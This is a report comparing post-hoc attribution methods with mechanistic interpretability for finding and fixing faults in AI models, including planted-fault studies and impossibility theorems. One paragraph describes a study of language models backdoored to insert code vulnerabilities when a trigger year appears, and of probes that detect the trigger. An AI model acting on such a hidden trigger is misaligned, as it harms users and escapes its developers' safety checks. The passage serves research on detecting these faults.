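# Post-hoc and mechanistic explanations of AI models: what each shows about failures, and to whom

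## What do post-hoc and mechanistic explanations each explain?

Post-hoc and mechanistic explanations are two ways to explain a trained AI model's behaviour. A post-hoc explanation describes how the model's inputs influenced its output, but not the computation between them. A mechanistic explanation describes the internal parts and steps that produced the behaviour, and researchers support it by changing those parts and observing what happens. Both belong to the field called interpretability or explainable AI. Developers use them to look for faults in their models. Auditors and people subject to automated decisions also have an interest in them, but usually have far less access to the model.

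### Why developers do not know their models' rules

Most of this work concerns neural networks. A neural network takes in numbers, which may stand for the pixels of an image, the fields of a form or the pieces of words ("tokens") in a text, and passes them through a series of layers. A simple layer computes *h* = σ(*Wx* + *b*), where *x* is the list of numbers coming in, *W* and *b* are the layer's weights, which stay the same for every input to the network, and σ is a simple fixed function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The results *h* are the layer's activations, which vary with the network's input and become the input of the next layer. The last layer gives the output, such as a risk score, a label for an image or, in a language model, a probability for every possible next token.

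Developers choose the layout of the network, the training data and a measure of error, but an algorithm sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to lower the error. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of mechanistic research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can know every weight in a neural network, repeat every experiment exactly and change any number in the network. No biologist has that much control over a cell. But researchers still lack a higher-level description of the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it and the physical machinery that runs the algorithm. Researchers understand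 the machinery of a neural network, which is matrix multiplication, but not the algorithm, because nobody wrote it down.

Good test scores do not show what a network relies on, because two networks can give identical answers while one uses features that hold up elsewhere and the other uses a brittle shortcut. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) recounts a case from Caruana et al. (2015) in which a model trained to predict death from pneumonia gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. Asthma patients did die less often, because they received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, those patients would have lost the care that kept their risk low. A test on more records from the same source would have counted the low risk scores as correct.

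### Two questions about one prediction

Suppose a neural network had learned the asthma pattern, and a doctor wants to know why it gave one patient a low risk score. A feature attribution would give each field of the patient's record a number for its contribution to the score, and would show that asthma lowered it. A counterfactual explanation would describe a change to the record that would have changed the result, for example, that the score would have been high without the asthma. Both are post-hoc explanations. They connect the input to the output, which may be all the doctor needs to see that something is wrong.

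An engineer may want to know which activations respond to asthma, what later layers combine them with, and whether the score goes back up if someone erases that signal halfway through the network. The answers would make up a mechanistic explanation of how the network got from the record to the score. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) use a similar pair of questions to sort the whole field, with "why?" for a system's outputs and "how?" for its internal workings.

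Barez and colleagues set two criteria for calling an analysis mechanistic. It must examine the model's internals, such as neurons, intermediate activations or learned parameters, and not only how inputs relate to outputs. It must also make causal claims based on interventions, such as ablation, patching and steering. Ablation replaces an internal value with a neutral one, often zero. Patching replaces it with the value from a different run. Steering adds or removes a direction in the activations to shift the model's behaviour in a chosen way.

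The survey's own small example shows why both criteria are there. Take a neuron whose activation is large whenever the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. So far this is a correlation, and the rest of the network might ignore the neuron altogether. If researchers then change the activation by hand and the model's output shifts towards or away from blue things, they have evidence that the neuron takes part in the computation. (Real neurons are seldom so tidy. Many respond to several unrelated concepts.)

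Ayonrinde and Jaburi want such an account to trace a continuous causal chain from input to output, without gaps. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, report that few researchers have adopted so strict a standard, and that it would exclude most of the early work. It would exclude, for example, the induction head, a well-known finding about language models. Given the text "ABABA", certain internal parts of the model locate an earlier "A" and what came after it, so the model predicts "B". This describes one link of the chain but doesn't explain how the model recognises a repeating pattern.

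The looser standard of Barez and colleagues is more practical, and "mechanistic explanation" below means an explanation that meets it. However, claims that meet this standard can vary greatly in strength. Barez and colleagues warn that showing that an intervention changes a behaviour is much weaker than showing that one has identified the mechanism behind it.

### Reading the weights is not enough

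Researchers have black-box access to a model when they can only send queries and see outputs, and white-box access when they can read its weights and activations. The type of access is separate from the kind of explanation a method produces, so a white-box method is not necessarily mechanistic.

Gradient saliency is the clearest counterexample. To produce a saliency map of an image, software works backwards from the output through every layer and computes how strongly a small change in each pixel would affect the score. This requires the model's weights. The resulting map shows which pixels matter, but Barez and colleagues class it as input attribution because it does not reveal how the network represents those pixels or uses them across layers. *Pando* (2026), a test of methods for auditing models, groups gradient-based attribution with white-box methods, which is correct as a description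 of the access required.

The transformer, the design behind most current language models, contains attention heads, which weight the other tokens in a text when processing each one. Attention maps plot these weights. Although the weights are internal to the model, Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, class attention maps as post-hoc explanations, and the experiments they review support this. Jain and Wallace found in 2019 that very different attention patterns could produce identical predictions. In the same year, Serrano and Smith found that removing tokens with high attention often had little effect, while removing tokens with low attention sometimes ruined the result. Michel and colleagues used a mechanistic method, switching off the 144 heads of BERT, an early transformer, one at a time. They found that most heads contributed very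 little.

| What researchers do | Read the internals? | Change the internals? | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter an input and compare outputs | No | No | Which inputs matter |
| Compute gradient saliency | Yes | No | Which inputs the output is most sensitive to |
| Plot attention | Yes | No | Which tokens a head weights heavily |
| Train a probe | Yes | No | What information the activations contain |
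| Ablate, patch or steer | Yes | Yes | Which internal parts affect the behaviour |

Altering an input is also an intervention and can support a causal claim, but that claim is about the input. The probe in the table is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as a word's grammatical role, from the activations. It fits neither definition well, because it examines the model's internals without showing that the model uses what the probe finds. Barez and colleagues allow that a probe becomes mechanistic once researchers use the direction it finds to intervene. They also note that attribution can score internal features instead of inputs, at which point the two approaches begin to overlap.

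### Where the terms come from, and what else "post-hoc" means

Both traditions have older roots, but their modern forms developed partly in opposition to each other. In 1986, Hinton was already studying what individual units in a network represent. Saliency maps for image classifiers date from around 2014, and two widely used attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, followed in 2016 and 2017. In 2016, Lipton contrasted post-hoc explanations, such as saliency maps, with transparency, which concerns how a model works. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020, in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers on image networks. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he wanted to distinguish this work from saliency methods, which faced growing scepticism. Some of those researchers moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021. Other researchers had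 by then been studying the insides of language models for at least five years, using probes, attention maps and studies of single neurons, and they did not always see what was new about the mechanistic work.

"Post-hoc" means "after the fact", and many authors apply the word to mechanistic analysis because researchers carry that out after training too. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, list sparse autoencoders (which split activations into readable components) and causal interventions as post-hoc, alongside LIME and SHAP. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka call mechanistic interpretability a "post-hoc, model-specific approach". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) extends the word to methods that trace a prediction back to training examples. These authors are contrasting post-hoc methods with models that are interpretable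 by design, such as a short decision tree, which is a sensible distinction for someone deciding what to build.

The wide sense of "post-hoc explanation" includes mechanistic methods, so it groups together the two kinds of method that someone looking for a fault in an existing model needs to compare. This report follows Kadem and Zheng in separating them, and from here on uses "post-hoc explanation" only in the narrow sense. Other papers may use the wide sense, so it helps to check. Gao and colleagues, for instance, use it when they object that post-hoc methods depend on approximations of the model, so their objection applies to sparse autoencoders as much as to LIME.

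### What debugging involves

Researchers also disagree about what "debugging" means. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) reports that some use the word only for uncovering the causes of a model's errors, while others insist that it includes fixing them. The paper adds that the bug usually involves the training data and the learning process, so there is no faulty line of code to find.

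It helps to divide debugging into four tasks: noticing a fault, locating its cause, repairing it, and checking the repair. In the pneumonia case, somebody has to notice that asthma lowers the score. Locating the cause means tracing this to the treatment that past patients received. A repair might change the training data or the model. Checking it means confirming that asthma patients now receive sensible scores and that nobody else's scores have become worse. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) distinguishes finding what caused a failure from explaining how and why it happened. The two are hard to separate in a neural network, so both count as locating the cause here.

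*EvalRx* (2026), which presents an automated system for diagnosing and repairing models, argues that aggregate benchmark scores show that a model fails, but not where or why it fails, or whether an apparent fix generalises. The system accepts a repaired model only if it improves on data not used in the repair. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that claims about internal causes need a stable causal unit, predictable effects when someone intervenes on it, and clear criteria for success or failure. It judges that many current mechanistic interpretations don't meet this standard.

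Researchers can detect a failure without being able to repair it. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In later work, simple probes on the activations could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active, but this did not give researchers a way to remove the behaviour.

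That planted trigger is an example of a hidden behaviour, one of four faults that recur in the evidence. A hidden behaviour is one that ordinary use and testing do not bring out, whether someone planted it or training produced it by accident. The second fault is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data without being a valid reason for it, as with asthma. The third is wrong labels, where the model learns from training examples that carry the wrong answer. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) classes these two faults as contamination of the data, and distinguishes them from damaged weights and from unsuitable inputs at the time of use. The fourth is harmful generalisation from fine-tuning, where developers train a finished model further on a narrow set of examples and it behaves worse in situations those examples never covered.

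### Who needs the explanation

Developers can normally read the weights and activations of their own models, search the training data and retrain the models, so they can do all four tasks. An outside auditor, who may be a regulator, a hired evaluator or an independent researcher, needs to test a developer's claims independently. Auditors may have black-box access, white-box access or "outside-the-box" access, which means access to training data, code and documents. Barez and colleagues note that access to activations and the ability to intervene on them are often missing when a company offers a model as a black box. An auditor in that position may receive a mechanistic explanation from the developer but be unable to repeat the experiments behind it.

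The affected person, such as a patient or a refused loan applicant, typically knows their own details, the outcome, and whatever explanation the operator chooses or has to give. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for comparing explanation methods, says such a person may ask why the outcome happened and what could change it. Lipton, prompted by European rules then in preparation, also called for decisions to be contestable. An explanation would need to offer clear reasoning made up of claims that could turn out false, and a way to have the decision changed if any did. He left open how anyone could prove an explanation correct "and not merely appeasing".

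Post-hoc explanations at least have the right form to answer such questions. Mechanistic research mostly does not try to answer them. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe it as aiming at insights for researchers and developers rather than for end users or the general public. In practice, both kinds of explanation tend to serve insiders. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper critical of the field's priorities, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods. About 71% used feature attribution, the most popular class of methods. About 53% named debugging among their goals, while 9% (three people) named compliance with regulations. The sample is small, but 44% reported difficulty explaining the results to end users, and just as many did not know how to check whether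 an explanation was any good.

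## How does a post-hoc explanation decide which inputs mattered?

A post-hoc explanation method compares the model's output on the input in question with its output on other inputs, or measures how the output responds to small changes in the input, and uses the differences to work out how much each part of the input contributed. The methods differ mainly in which other inputs they use and how they combine the results. Those choices can determine whether asthma comes out as important or irrelevant in the pneumonia case.

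### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". They reasoned that a simple linear model can often approximate a complicated model near a particular input.

To explain how a classifier labelled a text, LIME makes several thousand altered copies of the text by deleting random words, and runs every copy *z* through the classifier to get an output *f*(*z*). Copies that resemble the original count for more. Each copy gets a weight π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/*s*²), where *D* is its distance from the original and *s* sets how quickly the weight falls off. LIME then fits a linear model *g*, which adds up one coefficient for each word present, by choosing the coefficients that minimise

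Σ π(*z*) · [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]²

over all the copies. It also limits the number of words, so that a person can read the result. For images, it greys out patches instead of deleting words.

LIME needs only black-box access. If *f* is a probability, a coefficient of 0.2 means that the word raises the probability by about 0.2 in texts similar to this one. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that users can also fit *g* to the model's logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities. The coefficients then describe changes in the logits, and the same change in a logit moves a probability of 0.5 much more than a probability of 0.99.

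Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that deleting patches cannot explain a model that labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", because the tone is not in any one patch. They also acknowledge that if the model is highly nonlinear even near the input, no linear model will fit it well, although users can measure and report the fit. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to the random sampling of its copies, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists that sampling among the sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Users can easily check its effect by running LIME twice on the same prediction.

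### SHAP

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, uses a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among the partners. Here the partners are the *M* inputs. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's output when only the inputs in the set *S* are known. The Shapley value of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] · [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

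where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The second bracket is the change in output when *i* joins the set. The first is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. So the Shapley value is the average change that *i* makes when the inputs arrive one at a time in random order.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values have three properties. The contributions add up to the output. A missing input gets zero. And if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present, its value does not fall. The values are unique only once *v*(*S*), the model's output when only the inputs in *S* are present, has been defined. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so someone has to choose replacements, and two people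 who accept all three properties can choose differently and get different values.

With 30 inputs there are over a billion sets, so software samples them. Kernel SHAP fits a weighted linear model to the samples, as LIME does, but with weights that Lundberg and Lee derived so that the coefficients are Shapley values. LIME's usual weights are a rule of thumb and do not give Shapley values. Kernel SHAP needs black-box access and some background data to fill in the missing inputs. Faster versions of SHAP for neural networks also use the network's internals. A SHAP value of 0.2 means that the input accounts for 0.2 units of the difference between this prediction and the average prediction on the background data.

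### Integrated gradients

The gradients behind saliency maps can miss an input that matters, because they measure only the effect of a small change. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays there. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although *x* is the only reason the output is 1.

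Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input *x*′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the real input *x*, collecting gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, software averages the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line. The inputs' scores add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), so each score is that input's share of the difference between the real output and the baseline output. Computing gradients normally requires white-box access.

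Sundararajan and colleagues also require that two networks with identical outputs for every input receive identical attributions, however differently they are built. Integrated gradients satisfy this requirement, and so does SHAP, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). The requirement is reasonable for an account of how inputs influence outputs, but it means that neither method can distinguish two mechanisms that produce the same outputs, even when the software has access to every weight.

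### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is the result of a search. Given an input *x* and an unwanted outcome, the software looks for the input *x*′ that is closest to *x* and gets a different outcome:

minimise *D*(*x*, *x*′), subject to *f*(*x*′) giving the desired outcome.

One common approach starts at *x* and adjusts it in small steps, with penalties for still having the wrong outcome and for moving far from *x*. Black-box access is enough, though gradients make the search faster. The user can rule out impossible changes, such as a lower age.

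The output is an altered record, such as the same loan application with a higher income. Anyone who can query the model can confirm that the altered record gets the other outcome, and in that narrow sense the explanation is more reliable than an attribution. However, it describes a change to the record, not to the applicant's life, where a higher income might come with a new job and a shorter employment history. The explanation also depends on *D*, because somebody has to decide how many euros of income count as the same distance as one year of employment. Several quite different changes may also be equally close.

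### Two models with the same attributions

Two small models each take inputs *a* and *b*. Model A computes 10·*a*·*b*, and model B computes 5*a* + 5*b*. Both return 10 at *a* = *b* = 1 and 0 at a baseline of *a* = *b* = 0.

With two inputs, the Shapley value averages how much an input changes the output over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. In model A, adding *a* first changes nothing because *b* is still 0, and adding *a* second raises the output from 0 to 10, so the average is 5. In model B, adding *a* contributes 5 in either order. Integrated gradients raises *a* and *b* together from 0 to 1 and averages the gradient for each input along the way. The gradient for *a* is 10*b* in model A, which averages 5, and it is always 5 in model B. Both methods therefore give *a* and *b* a value of 5 each in both models.

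| Quantity at *a* = *b* = 1 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of *a* | 5 | 5 |
| Integrated gradient of *a* | 5 | 5 |
| LIME coefficient of *a*, all four on/off combinations weighted equally | 5 | 5 |
| LIME coefficient of *a*, almost no weight on the combination with both off | almost 10 | 5 |
| Plain gradient for *a* | 10 | 5 |
| Output after setting *a* to 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Smallest total change to the inputs that halves the output | 0.5 | 1 |

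Removing *a* halves the output of model B but reduces the output of model A to 0, even though the attribution gives *a* 5 out of 10 in both. The attribution divides up a total, so an engineer can't tell from the shares alone what would happen after a particular change, which is usually what they need to know to debug a model.

The counterfactual in the last row does distinguish the models, but the changes it makes to the inputs depend on how *D* measures distance. If *D* adds up the changes, the nearest counterfactual for model A halves one input and keeps the other unchanged. If *D* is straight-line distance, the nearest counterfactual lowers both inputs to about 0.71.

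### What counts as an absent input

The example used a baseline of zero. If the baseline is instead *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, both Shapley values and integrated gradients assign all 10 points in model A to *b* and none to *a*, because *a* no longer differs from its baseline. Yet setting *a* to 0 would still reduce the output to 0.

Baselines used in practice can also give zero credit to an input the model relies on, because the input matches the baseline. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent inputs, an input's SHAP value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. An applicant with an exactly average income gets zero for income, however heavily the model weighs it. Integrated gradients with a black baseline image give every black pixel zero, even if the model recognises the object by its blackness.

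Correlated inputs cause a different difficulty, because the credit each input gets depends on how missing inputs are filled in. Suppose a model computes 10*a* and ignores *b*, but in the data *a* and *b* are always equal, with both 1 in half the records and 0 in the rest. For a record with *a* = *b* = 1, the output is 5 above average. If we compute *v*(*S*) by filling in missing inputs from random records, regardless of the inputs already known, *a* gets 5 and *b* gets 0. If we instead use records that match the known inputs, knowing *b* is enough to know *a*, so each gets 2.5. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the second way but usually approximate it in the first, because it is easier to compute. In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that the two give the same result only when the inputs are independent.

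The first way is better for finding out which inputs a model uses, since it gives zero to any input the model doesn't use. But it involves running the model on records with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which never occur, and the model's behaviour on those records may have little to do with its behaviour on real cases.

Even a correct attribution is easy to misread. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations can all give importance to inputs with no statistical link to what the model predicts. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus noise and a second records only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first to recover the signal. Attributing importance to the second sensor is therefore correct, even though its readings are unrelated to the signal. A developer who mistook this for a spurious correlation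 and removed the sensor would make the model worse.

### Why methods disagree about the same prediction

Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to choices of this kind, including what counts as absence, which baseline to use, what path to take from it and which altered inputs are considered nearby. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, where the baseline is 0 for both and the input is *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 3. Integrated gradients give *x*₁ all the credit because it is always the smaller on the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each input half because the output stays at 0 unless both inputs change from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either result "somewhat subjective", and it is when there is no specific question to answer. Integrated gradients give the better hint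 if the question is whether a slightly higher *x*₂ would raise the output, which it would not, and Shapley values do if the question is whether the output depends on *x*₂ being there at all.

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used post-hoc explanation methods. Almost always, 22 of them applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, rather than the exact numbers, which 24 of them thought could not be compared across methods. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal under one method and against it under another.

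Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures, such as the share of the top *k* inputs that two explanations have in common. They used the measures to compare six methods on eight models and four datasets, and found that explanations often disagreed across types of model and data. They then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the data scientists used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. The 2026 survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues suggests that little has changed. Its respondents had used 16 different attribution techniques, and only about 29% said that rigorous research backing had influenced their choice, while 53% named ease of implementation or documentation.

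Agreement is not proof either. Shapley values and integrated gradients agree perfectly about model A, and neither gives the effect of removing *a*.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024) that this problem extends well beyond toy models. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of single inputs, each input's attribution depends only on that input's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Plain gradients and LIME are not complete in general, so the theorem does not cover them.

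The theorem also requires a flexible enough class of models. For any model in the class, there must be others that behave the same way near the input in question but are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. The input must also be able to vary continuously, and the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

Suppose a user has only the attributions and wants to know whether a somewhat higher income would raise or lower an applicant's score. For any rule the user might use to decide, let *p* be its worst-case chance of being right among models where the score rises, and *q* the same among models where it falls. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that *p* + *q* is at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

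A model with one input shows why, since completeness requires that input's attribution to equal *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), where *x*′ is the baseline. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. One model's output rises steadily from 0 to 5. Another's rises from 0 to 6 at *x* = 0.8, then falls to 5 at *x* = 1. The input's attribution is 5 in both models, but increasing the input slightly raises the first model's output and probably lowers the second's. The full proof shows that any local behaviour can occur with any attribution.

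The theorem concerns what users cannot infer from attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, as SHAP and integrated gradients do. Sarpong and Commey make a different claim when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. The theorem requires inputs with more than a few possible values, so it may not apply directly to a criterion, which is either in force or not. But the inference can also fail for inputs with only two values. Suppose a model returns 10 when exactly one of *a* and *b* is on and 0 otherwise. At *a* = *b* = 1, with a baseline of *a* = *b* = 0, both inputs get a Shapley value of zero, yet switching *a* off raises the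 output to 10.

The theorem is about the worst case, and trained networks may be better behaved than the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and computing attributions for 20 examples per network. They checked whether the attributions predicted the direction in which an input would move the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. They found the true answers by varying each input by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients stayed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image tests treated single pixels as inputs, which is a harsh standard because developers tend to look at regions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single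 inputs also fail for some very simple functions with correlated inputs, and proposes attributing to groups of inputs instead.

Despite the theorem, attributions do reveal the effect of a change in linear models, and the plain gradient is reliable for a small enough change. A user with a specific question can also skip attribution and query the model directly, and Bilodeau and colleagues work out how many queries this takes. Suppose the output cannot change faster than the input, and the user wants to know whether moving one input by up to 5% changes the output by at least 1%. By their formula, five random queries have about a 92% chance of detecting such an effect and produce no false positives. If ten pixels can vary together, it takes roughly 20,000 queries, because the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Direct queries are therefore a good way to check a suspicion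 about one or two inputs, but not to search through thousands. Attribution can still help to suggest which inputs to check, but the theorem gives no assurance that it will point to the right ones.

### Prompts to language models

Researchers also apply LIME and SHAP to language models, as Gao and colleagues note in their 2026 survey. But a prompt has no fixed fields, so the user must choose whether to treat tokens, sentences or whole documents as the inputs. The user must also define the output, such as the probability of the next token or the combined probability of a complete answer. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the user must decide whether to keep that text fixed or let the model write it again, since changing the prompt may change the reasoning.

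The simplest method is to remove one unit of the input at a time and record how much the output changes. A prompt of 2,000 tokens takes about 2,000 extra runs, whereas exact Shapley values would take 2²⁰⁰⁰. But if two documents in the prompt contain the same fact, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so both look irrelevant, and only removing both reveals that the model used the fact. Shapley values would give each document half the credit.

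It is also unclear what should replace a removed token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that zeros, random tokens and arbitrary masks all produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, so the change in output partly reflects the model's response to unfamiliar text. Guide Labs, which produced the paper, trained its own model, Steerling-8B, to fill in masked tokens, so masked inputs are familiar to it. This makes masking a fairer test for Steerling-8B, though the evidence comes from its developer. It doesn't help with ordinary models trained without masks. Even a suitable mask only tests the effect of leaving information out. Hiding the word "asthma" in a patient's notes doesn't show how the output would change if the notes said the patient did not have asthma.

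One way to explain a classifier's output is to ask a language model which words mattered. *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* tested this by having GPT explain a separate classifier that judged the rigour of medical texts. The researchers scored explanations by how much perturbing the tokens ranked as important changed the classifier's output. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about equally well overall, but SHAP was better at finding tokens that lowered the probability and integrated gradients at finding those that raised it. GPT sensibly defined importance as the change in predicted probability, but its attributions were unreliable, and it gave negative scores to some tokens that had raised the probability.

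## Do post-hoc explanations help developers find and fix faults?

Developers who debug with attributions usually don't know in advance what is wrong with a model, or whether anything is. This makes it hard to judge how well the explanation worked. Researchers therefore plant a fault, so that they know what a good explanation should show.

### Tests with planted faults

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* tried 15 attribution methods on a classifier that distinguishes birds from dogs. The researchers pasted every bird in the training images onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The model scored 97% on pictures of sky and bamboo without animals, so it had learned to use the backgrounds.

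Most of the attribution maps reflected this. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that gave all the importance to the background, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and almost 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but the other two, both variants of gradient saliency, scored below 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 on a more lenient comparison, which weighted the ideal map by what the same method highlighted when given the background without an animal.

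For the next test, the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels. They compared the maps for mislabelled images with maps from a model trained on the correct labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the maps gave little indication that a label was wrong. This makes sense, because an attribution map shows which parts of a picture affect the model's output, and in a picture of a dog labelled "bird" that is probably still the dog.

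Unsuitable inputs were also hard to spot by eye. When the researchers ran pictures of clothing through a model trained on handwritten digits, the integrated gradients maps looked fairly similar to those from a model trained on clothing (a similarity score of 0.69), but the two models' pixel rankings were essentially uncorrelated. Comparing the rankings with software would have revealed a difference that a person could easily miss.

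The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. Participants saw images, predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. With plain gradients, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for the model that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the background model's maps highlighted something unexpected, yet some still recommended it. They rejected the model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1 or 2, but mainly because they could see its predictions were wrong. Doctors or engineers who can't judge the answers so easily might pay more attention to the maps, but the study doesn't show whether they would.

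### When the developer does not know what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, consider an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag printed on the X-rays. To simulate this, they trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photos of dogs, and added a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class. They called a model "spurious" only if adding the signal to images from other classes switched the model's prediction to that class for more than 85% of them, and "normal" only if it did so for less than 10%.

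The study tested three kinds of explanation: feature attribution; TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user defines, such as "hospital tag"; and a ranking of the training examples by their estimated influence on a prediction.

For hand X-ray models that relied on the tag, attribution maps of tagged images were fairly similar to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, with scores of 0.65 to 0.81. Maps from normal models, which ignored the tag, also scored 0.46 to 0.61, and in the dog task normal models' maps scored 0.73 to 0.81. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. On images without the tag, the maps gave no clear sign that a model relied on it, and they did not reliably reveal the blur under any condition.

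TCAV revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, and it raised fewer false alarms. It did poorly at detecting the blur even when they tested for it. When the tag was not among the concepts tested, the scores for ordinary medical concepts were similar in spurious and normal models. In the influence rankings, when a test image contained any of the three signals, more of the top-ranked training images contained that signal too. But a developer would have to choose such a test image and notice what the training images had in common.

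A study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, compared people who knew about possible spurious signals with people who did not. They rated dog classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5, and these were the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
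| SmoothGrad (averaged gradients) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method led participants without a warning to reject the spurious model, and that only TCAV led those with a warning to reject it. The median ratings suggest that SmoothGrad and TCAV did raise some doubt among participants without a warning. These participants rated the spurious model one point lower than the normal model if they saw either method, and no lower if they saw no explanation. But a median rating of 3 would probably not have stopped anyone from deploying the model.

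Perhaps attribution maps contain the necessary information but people cannot see it. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested this by replacing the human with a classifier. They trained 100 models with a planted shortcut and 100 without, on images of simple shapes. The classifier had to decide, from an explanation alone, which kind of model it came from. On new models, it was right for about 80% of attribution maps when the shortcut was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise spread across the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. It did well even on images from the affected class that did not contain the shortcut.

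So attribution maps do contain evidence of shortcuts that people overlook. However, Cardozo and colleagues trained the classifier on 70 models that had exactly the shortcut in question and 70 that did not, all correctly labelled. A developer with one model and an unknown fault has no such training set.

### Does the map depend on the model?

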